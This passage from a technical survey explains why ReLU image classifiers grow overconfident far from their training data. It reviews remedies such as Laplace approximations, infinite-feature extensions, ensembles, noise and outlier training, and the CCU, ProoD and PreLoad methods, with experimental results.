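In the limit far from the data, almost every network in the average gives one class a probability near 1, so the averaged probability of class A is the share of networks that predict A. This share is exactly Φ(a/b), or 84.1% when a/b is 1. When a/b is 8, as in the fourth column, fewer than one network in 10¹⁵ predicts class B, so the approximation understates the certainty. In the last column, the variance grows like δ³, so the spread across networks outgrows the mean and the averaged probability approaches 50%.

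### What the theorems guarantee

Kristiadi and colleagues prove two bounds on the far-away confidence of a two-class ReLU network, both based on the approximation above. Theorem 2.4 needs a Gaussian only on the last layer's weights, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The earlier layers stay fixed and supply the features φ(x). The limit along any ray is then at most

σ(‖μ‖/√(πλ_min(Σ)/8)),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. In the proof, m is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ in size, and v is at least λ_min(Σ)‖φ‖², so the length of φ cancels.

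Theorem 2.3 covers a Gaussian on all the weights, provided there are at least as many weights as inputs. Its bound is

σ(‖u‖/(s_min(J)√(πλ_min(Σ)/8))),

where u lists the slopes of f in the last linear region, J contains the derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and s_min is the smallest singular value. Neither theorem requires the Gaussian to be a good approximation of the posterior. Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction satisfies them.

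The bounds exclude complete certainty, but they don't show that confidence is lower far from the data than near it. The last-layer bound holds at every distance, so it also applies to the training examples. If the averaged classifier is 99% confident about any of them, the bound can't be below 99%.

The theorems also show that, for networks without biases, confidence never exceeds its limit along the ray. This is because m is proportional to δ and v to δ² along the whole ray, so the size of m/√(1 + πv/8) keeps growing with δ. Brightening a familiar image can therefore only raise the averaged confidence.

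In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, suppose the logit gap is wx, with a single weight w, and the prior variance is set so that training ends at w = 4.6. This weight gives 99% confidence at both points. The Laplace approximation assigns w a standard deviation of 6.4. Averaging over w gives 75.1% confidence at the training points and 75.8% far away. This removes the extreme confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence at the training points, to slightly below its level far away.

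Confidence drops with distance only if the outputs for distant inputs depend on combinations of features that the training data leave undetermined. The Gaussian over the weights is wide in those directions. Networks with biases and many features can behave this way, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### Laplace approximations on images

The width of the Gaussian also depends on the prior variance, which Kristiadi and colleagues treat as a setting to tune after training. They show that confidence falls everywhere as this variance rises, and that setting it to zero gives back the original network. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), engineers can choose the variance with a validation set, or by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood, which measures how well the model as a whole explains the training data. Neither method uses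 inputs far from the training data unless someone adds them.

Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance to give high probabilities to the correct classes of familiar images and high entropy on images of uniform noise. They then tested the classifiers on uniform noise multiplied by 100 or 2,000. The test inputs therefore lay in the same kinds of directions as the tuning noise, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

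In the two-class experiments, each classifier separated the two classes of a dataset that were hardest to tell apart. On noise multiplied by 100, the original classifiers had mean confidences of 98.8% to 100%. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the mean to between 50.6% and 53.5% for the three colour datasets, close to the ideal 50%, but only to 67.5% for digits. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%, and on CIFAR-10 test photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%. The predicted classes didn't change, so accuracy stayed the same.

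With all the classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the mean confidences were:

| Trained on | Original network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

The diagonal version treats all weights as independent, while the Kronecker-factored version keeps some of the correlations within each layer. The last-layer method averaged 100 sampled networks. With so few samples, confidence would be about 15% even if each network were equally likely to favor any of the ten classes, because some class would get more than a tenth of the votes by chance. The 17.4% for CIFAR-10 is therefore nearly ideal.

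Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well on distant inputs, but the last-layer result for MNIST contradicts this. Its confidence was 99.9% on scaled noise and 98.4% on real digits. The digit had the higher confidence in only 9.6% of random pairs of a digit and a noise image. The theorems cover only two classes, but this failure resembles the fourth column of the first table, where the limit is so close to 100% that the difference doesn't matter.

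On ordinary unfamiliar pictures, averaging mostly lowered the general level of confidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the chance that it was more confident on a familiar photograph than on a house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

The last-layer method took 1.7 seconds to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the original network and 100 seconds or more for the two all-layer methods.

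### Adding endlessly many bends

A finite ReLU network's variance grows only quadratically because its bends eventually run out. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add ReLU features whose bends continue at regular intervals forever. Each feature has an independent random weight with mean zero. As the bends become infinitely dense, a feature that bends at c contributes (x − c)² to the variance at x, and only bends between 0 and x contribute. The total is

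s²∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s²x³/3,

where the constant s² sets the strength. A mirrored set of features covers negative inputs. For an input with N entries, the method averages |xᵢ|³s²/3 over the entries, so one growing entry is enough to raise the variance.

Infinite width alone would not achieve this. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that under the usual kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, variance still grows quadratically with distance from the origin. The network's random units mostly bend near the origin, whereas the new features add bends at every distance.

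The method adds this random function independently to each logit of a Bayesian network. This leaves the mean logits unchanged and adds little variance near the origin, where centred and suitably scaled data lie. By Theorem 4, for any number of classes K and any nonzero input, the probability of every class approaches 1/K as the input's scale δ grows. The proof uses the same linearization in the weights and a multiclass version of the approximation. The mean logits grow like δ and their standard deviations like δ^1.5, so the rescaled logits shrink towards zero like 1/√δ.

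This guarantee comes from a rule chosen in advance. The extra variance depends on an input's distance from the origin, not on which weights fit the training data, so averaging over the trained network's plausible weights alone did not produce the uncertainty.

On uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension lowered the mean confidence of a Kronecker-factored Laplace network from 64.5% to 29.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% for SVHN. The ideal is 10%, but the experiment averaged only ten samples. If each sample votes for one of the ten classes at random, the leading class gets 27.5% of the votes on average, so the SVHN network was already as uncertain as this test could show. In regression on a wine-quality dataset, the extension barely changed the typical error bar near the data, from 0.126 to 0.129, but raised it from 24 to 1,949 far away.

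The basic method adds little variance near the origin, so it does little for unfamiliar images with valid pixel values. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the activations of each hidden layer, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the familiar ones. With a threshold that accepted 95% of test digits, a last-layer Laplace classifier also accepted 19.1% of clothing pictures. The extension reduced this to 1.3%. For handwritten letters, which look more like digits, the share fell only from 23.3% to 21.9%.

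The extension needs no retraining. Each prediction requires one additional pass through the trained network, one kernel calculation per layer and some random noise for each sampled network. This is little extra computation compared with the many passes that Bayesian averaging already needs.

How much the extension worsens calibration depends on the images used to tune it. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on about 94.3% of test images, and its mean confidence was 93.4% before the extension. Tuning the extension on familiar images alone left mean confidence at 93.1%. Including noise images in the tuning improved the detection of unfamiliar images but lowered mean confidence on familiar ones to 85.9%. The calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, rose from 2.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone when calibration matters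 more than detection.

### Ensembles and dropout

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are simpler methods that also average several networks. A deep ensemble trains the same architecture from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off a random selection of its units each time it makes a prediction. A ReLU network with some units switched off is still a ReLU network, so the voting argument applies to both methods.

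Ulmer and Cinà analyse what happens to such averages when a single feature grows. Their Theorem 1 covers four measures of uncertainty:

- the largest averaged class probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and so isolates disagreement between networks.

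They assume that each network's matrix V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. They conclude that the gradient of each measure with respect to the input shrinks to zero, so the measure levels off.

This assumption allows ties, in which the growing feature raises two logits equally. The prediction can then remain sensitive to the other features, so the gradient need not vanish. The measures still converge along the ray, even without the assumption, because the logits of every finite ReLU network eventually change linearly along it. The network's class probabilities therefore converge, and so does any continuous measure computed from finitely many such networks.

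The fixed level of uncertainty can be high or low. Suppose five networks each become certain of one of two classes. If they split three to two, the averaged confidence is 60% and the entropy is 97% of its maximum. If they all agree, confidence is 100% and both the entropy and the mutual information are zero. Whether these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, as Ulmer and Cinà infer from the theorem, therefore depends on the level. A measure that settled at maximum uncertainty on every ray would detect distant inputs very well. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the level depends on the diversity of the networks.

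Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the Bayesian theorems, which also predict that confidence settles at a fixed level. In the infinite-feature extension, that level is 1/K. The main difference is that a Gaussian over weights always includes some networks that predict the other class, while the members of a finite ensemble can all predict the same class. The ensemble's confidence can then reach 100%, and so can that of a Bayesian average over only ten or a hundred samples.

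Averaging restores uncertainty in some experiments but not in others. On the two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. In the image experiments on the infinite-feature extension, a deep ensemble trained on digits had a mean confidence of 99.9% on uniform noise with valid pixel values, so its members almost always agreed on a wrong answer despite their independent random starts. On the same kind of noise, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was more confident than a single network (73.9% compared with 64.7%), while the SVHN ensemble was less confident (48.1% compared with 68.9%).

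### Results from 2025

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty in two-class problems. On out-of-distribution data, all the fully connected ReLU models gave extreme probabilities, while two Bayesian models that are not neural networks, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, gave probabilities around 50%. The ReLU models had little or no uncertainty on these inputs, regardless of the number of training examples. The paper suggests that the cause may be the use of ReLU networks in approximate Bayesian inference. This fits the formula for the limit, since an approximation with too little variance makes a/b large.

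Another possible remedy is to change the Gaussian's shape instead of widening it. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) makes it follow the curved set of weights that fit the data. On a dataset of two crescents, the standard linearised Laplace method spread uncertainty over large regions, including areas far from the data. The new method was nearly certain inside each crescent and concentrated its uncertainty along the decision boundary and far from the data. However, the paper also counts it as an advantage that the method can stay confident away from the data where the network has learned a valid pattern, which helps only if the pattern continues there. The experiment also doesn't establish a limit for the confidence along a ray.

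The linear growth that makes a softmax overconfident can make other models uncertain. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on an earlier theorem about models that estimate the probability density of a ReLU network's features and treat low density as a lack of evidence. If the rows of V are linearly independent, the features move off to infinity along almost every ray. A density with bounded derivatives must approach zero there because it integrates to one, so the evidence for any prediction disappears and the model becomes uncertain.

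## Can a network be built or trained to be unsure far from its data?

Engineers can train a classifier to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar inputs. This lowers its confidence on similar inputs, but Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to almost any weights, so a ReLU classifier trained this way still becomes certain far enough from its training data. Keeping confidence low at every distance requires a different architecture, such as one with a second model that detects unfamiliar inputs.

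### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues mix noise images into the training data and penalise the network for being confident about them. They call this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). The loss is

(1/N) Σ L_CE(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ E[L_out(f, Z)],

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, Z is a random noise image, E is the average over such images, and L_out is the logarithm of the network's confidence. The second term is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. With λ = 1, as in their experiments, half of every training batch is noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast.

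A network can be unsure about a noise image but certain about a slightly different one. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces the second term with

λ E[max L_out(f, u)],

where the maximum covers every image u that differs from Z by at most 0.3 in each pixel. At each training step, an optimiser makes 40 small changes to the noise to raise the network's confidence, and the network then learns to be unsure about the result. The tests used a stronger attack with 200 changes.

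For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| On blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| On adversarially chosen noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| On house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| On CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
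| On photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA made the network less confident on the kind of noise used in training, but the optimiser could still find nearby noise that the network classified with high confidence. ACET lowered confidence on that noise too. Neither method made the network less confident on CIFAR-100 images or classrooms, which look much more like its training photographs than noise does. Similarly, ACET lowered the digit classifier's mean confidence much more on clothing (from 65.4% to 23.9%) than on handwritten letters (from 82.1% to 75.2%).

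ACET also lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence from 100% to 63.3% on test photographs that an optimiser had altered to cause mistakes, although the classifier had never trained on such images. But confidence was almost useless for detecting the altered photographs. In random pairs of one altered and one unaltered photograph, the unaltered one had the higher confidence only 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

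Hein and colleagues then repeated their scaling test on the ACET classifiers, where α is again the factor at which noise reaches 99.9% confidence:

| Trained on | Median α, normal training | Median α, ACET | ACET, above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

As the theorem predicts, scaling still led to near-certainty. On CIFAR-10, this required noise with a norm of about 1,450, which is 26 times the largest norm of a valid image. On MNIST, the factor is very large because the logits are practically constant along these rays, and the gap between them grows on average by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ each time α increases by 1.

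On CIFAR-100, ACET didn't change the median factor by which images had to be scaled to reach near-certainty. But it did change the classifier's behaviour on valid images. After projection to the permitted pixel range, none of the scaled images kept a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.8% of them under normal training.

### Training on real images

At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, a similar method that uses a large collection of real images instead of noise. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tested it with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. After normal training, a CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image in 87.3% of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 image. Outlier exposure raised this to 95.3%, while training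 on noise had not helped.

This was a favourable test, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, so the training outliers closely resembled the unfamiliar test images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) used a different collection, OpenImages, because Tiny Images has offensive labels. With OpenImages, outlier exposure no longer helped a CIFAR-100 classifier recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar (77.4% of pairs, compared with 77.7% after normal training). It still helped with house numbers, raising the figure from 81.9% to 92.3%.

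Outlier exposure doesn't help far from the data. Rashid and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 10,000 and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted all the scaled noise, as did a normally trained one.

Another option is to add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on the outliers. If the network computes this class's logit in the same way as the others, it will choose the class far along a ray only if that logit has the largest final slope. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, such classifiers accepted 20% of the scaled noise on average, with a standard error of 20 points. One run that accepted everything and four that accepted nothing would give these figures. On SVHN the average was 80% with the same standard error, which would fit four runs that accepted everything and one that accepted nothing.

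### Adding density models

Hein and colleagues thought that density models were a less promising remedy, because the powerful ones sometimes rate unfamiliar images as common. Meinke and Hein nevertheless took this route, using mixtures of Gaussians, which are less powerful but behave predictably far from the data. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits one mixture p_in to the training data and another, p_out, to the background, meaning the outlier images. The probability of class y is then

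P(y|x) = [p_in(x)·P_f(y|x) + λp_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λp_out(x)],

where P_f is the softmax output of an ordinary network and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. Where the training data are much denser than the background, the formula returns the network's own probabilities. Where the background is much denser, it returns 1/K for every class. The ranking of the classes never changes.

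Write r for p_in(x)/(λp_out(x)). Since P_f can't exceed 1, no class can have a probability above

(1 + Kr)/(K(1 + r)) ≤ (1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

So r only needs to approach zero far from the data. Meinke and Hein ensure this by keeping every background Gaussian wider than every data Gaussian. A wider Gaussian's density falls more slowly with distance, so the background density eventually dominates in every direction.

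For example, take images with 784 pixels and one Gaussian of each kind, with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. At a distance ρ from the centre, with λ = 1,

log r = 784 log 2 − 0.375ρ².

Data from the narrow Gaussian typically lie at a distance of about 28, where log r is 249 and the network's confidence is unchanged. The two densities are equal at a distance of 38. At 40, r is below 10⁻²⁴ and every class has a probability of almost exactly 1/K.

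Theorem 3.1 of Meinke and Hein gives an explicit distance. For any ε > 0, no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K if the distance from x to the nearest training input is at least

D + δ(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ√(2/Δ)·√log((K − 1)A/(ελβ)).

The formula compares one data Gaussian of width σ with one background Gaussian of width θ:

- Δ is θ²/σ² − 1, which is larger when the background Gaussian is much wider.
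- δ is the distance between the two centres.
- D is the distance from the nearest training input to the centre of the data Gaussian.
- β is the height of the background Gaussian, and A is the sum of the heights of all the data Gaussians.

The last term in the printed theorem is missing a factor of √2 that follows from the steps of the proof, so the distance it gives can be too short. With a single training example in one dimension, both Gaussians centred on it, widths of 1 and 2, K = 10, λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the printed formula gives a distance of 3.16, where confidence can still be 14.1%, above the stated bound of 10.1%. Including the factor gives a distance of 4.47, where the bound holds. The limit of 1/K is correct either way.

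A corollary bounds confidence over a neighbourhood of an input by combining the highest possible data density there with the lowest background density. Meinke and Hein drew 200 uniform noise images for each of five datasets. Around each image, they found the largest neighbourhood in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K, then searched it for images to which other classifiers assigned high confidence. For the classifiers trained with outlier exposure, the search always found an image that received higher confidence than the median test image. For those trained with ACET, which here used Tiny Images instead of noise, it found no such image on three datasets and found one in 3.0% and 3.5% of cases on the other two. CCU could not fail this test because its own guarantee defined the neighbourhoods.

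CCU doesn't help much with inputs close to the data. A CCU classifier trained on digits gave a digit higher confidence than a handwritten letter in 92.0% of pairs, compared with 95.8% for outlier exposure and 89.2% for normal training. Meinke and colleagues explain that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough to give guarantees this close to complex image data. The mixtures also model some in-distribution images poorly. CCU gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, treating them as almost pure background.

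### A second network with negative weights

Meinke and colleagues replace the two densities with a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar. Their method, ProoD, computes

P(y|x) = q(x)·P_f(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K, with q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))),

where g is a ReLU network whose output weights are all negative. This constraint is what makes the classifier unsure far from the data. The units in the last hidden layer of g can't be negative, and far along a ray they change linearly, so each one either grows or stays constant. If at least one grows, its negative output weight drives g to minus infinity. Then q approaches zero and every class approaches 1/K.

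The argument fails only if every unit in that layer stays constant along the ray. Meinke and colleagues did not find this in any case they checked.

ProoD also gives guarantees close to unfamiliar images, using interval bounds. The calculation starts with the range of values each pixel can take if it changes by at most 0.01. It then computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit, layer by layer, which gives an upper limit on q. If q can't exceed 0.2 anywhere in the neighbourhood and there are ten classes, confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%. Training lowers these limits for the outlier images.

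*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced an earlier method, GOOD, which applies interval bounds to the classifier itself, and claimed almost no loss of accuracy. Meinke and colleagues dispute this, putting GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91%, compared with about 95% for a normal ResNet. GOOD has to use shallow networks because interval bounds become loose in deep ones. ProoD needs the bounds only for its small discriminator, so its main classifier can be as deep as necessary.

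The guarantees near the data are real but weak. A ProoD classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident on the familiar photograph than on a house number in 98.3% of pairs. If an adversary can alter the house numbers, the guaranteed figure is 53.3%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar data, the figures are 76.6% and 17.3%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method available at the time could guarantee rejecting a useful share of unfamiliar ones.

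*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified methods can't compete with adversarially trained ones when each pixel may change by 8/255. Even at 0.01, about a third of that, the comparison is mixed. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed figures were higher for three of four sets of unfamiliar images than the figures ACET and a similar method, ATOM, achieved under actual attacks. On CIFAR-100, ATOM did much better under attack, with 67.0% for house numbers against ProoD's guaranteed 19.7%. But ATOM's accuracy was 68%, nine points lower than with normal training, and a stronger attack might reduce the 67.0%.

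### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues also add an extra class, but they make its logit grow faster than all the others. Let G(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The original logits are w_c·G(x) + b_c, as usual. The extra logit is

Σ uⱼGⱼ(x)² + b, with every uⱼ > 0.

Far along a ray, the original logits change linearly with the distance t, but the extra logit grows like t² because of the squares, so it overtakes them. By Theorem 6, for a ReLU network and almost any input, the extra class has the highest probability far enough along the ray, and the proof shows that this probability approaches 100%.

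The theorem requires that no two outputs in G have the same slope along the ray. This condition is stricter than necessary and often false, since any two units that are off both have slope zero. The proof works as long as at least one output keeps changing. If all of them are constant, so are the logits, and the extra class may not have the highest probability.

A weaker result, Theorem 4, covers any network and states that no original class can approach 100%. Completing the square gives a short proof. The lead of class c over the extra class is

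Σ (w_cjGⱼ − uⱼGⱼ²) + b_c − b ≤ Σ w_cj²/(4uⱼ) + b_c − b,

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the input. It can be enormous, however. With 100 hidden units, every w_cj equal to 1, every uⱼ equal to 0.01 and equal biases, the lead can reach 2,500, which allows a confidence of practically 100%.

Neither theorem gives the distance from the data at which the network becomes unsure. Suppose that for positive x, two classes have the logits 2x and 0, and the extra class has the logit 0.1x² − 10. The extra class has the largest logit only when x is above about 24.1. If the training data end at x = 3, then x = 10 is far outside them, but the first class still has a probability above 99.999999% there.

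With this method, called PreLoad, the classifier becomes certain that an input far from the data belongs to none of the original classes, instead of giving every class equal probability. Discarding the extra class and rescaling the remaining probabilities would bring back the original overconfidence, because the gaps between the original logits still grow.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 real images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, PreLoad rejected all noise multiplied by 10,000 on each of five datasets. It also rejected every input made by moving ordinary noise a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the last hidden layer of a standard network did equally well on both tests.

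The methods differed more on inputs close to the data. These are the shares of unfamiliar images that each method accepted at the same kind of threshold:

| Method | CIFAR-100 images, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images, trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Gaussian mixture on the last hidden layer | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 33.4% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 26.5% | 79.4% |
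| PreLoad | 27.3% | 80.5% |
| PreLoad, added to a trained network | 35.9% | 88.9% |

PreLoad and the ordinary extra class performed almost identically here. The improvement in the first column therefore comes from training an extra class on real outliers, and the squared outputs matter only at larger distances. No method improved on normal training in the second column.

### Accuracy and the choice of outliers

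The table gives the change in accuracy on familiar images, in percentage points, relative to normal training in the same study:

| Method | Unfamiliar images in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Proven limit far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | Blurred noise | 0.0 | −0.8 | None |
| ACET | Altered blurred noise | +0.4 | −0.3 | None |
| Outlier exposure | Tiny Images | +0.9 | −1.4 | None |
| CCU | Tiny Images | −0.2 | −2.6 | 1/K for each class |
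| ProoD | OpenImages | 0.0 | −0.2 | 1/K for each class |
| PreLoad | 300,000 random images | −1.4 | −5.4 | Extra class approaches 100% |
| PreLoad, added to a trained network | 300,000 random images | −0.4 | −0.5 | Extra class approaches 100% |

Accuracy changes of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The accuracy losses of CCU and PreLoad on CIFAR-100 are harder to attribute to chance, although Meinke and Hein describe CCU as having no loss of accuracy. Adding PreLoad to a trained network and training for ten more epochs avoids most of the loss, but the network then rejects fewer unfamiliar images close to the data.

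All of these methods assume that engineers can collect inputs that certainly don't belong to any of the classes. Noise meets this requirement but teaches the network little about realistic images. A large collection of web images teaches it more but may contain objects the classifier should recognise, so engineers have to filter it. The limiting behaviour far from the data doesn't depend on this choice, because it follows from the wide Gaussians, the negative weights or the squared outputs.

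The experiments all concern image classifiers. Rashid and colleagues name language models as a possible next step for PreLoad.
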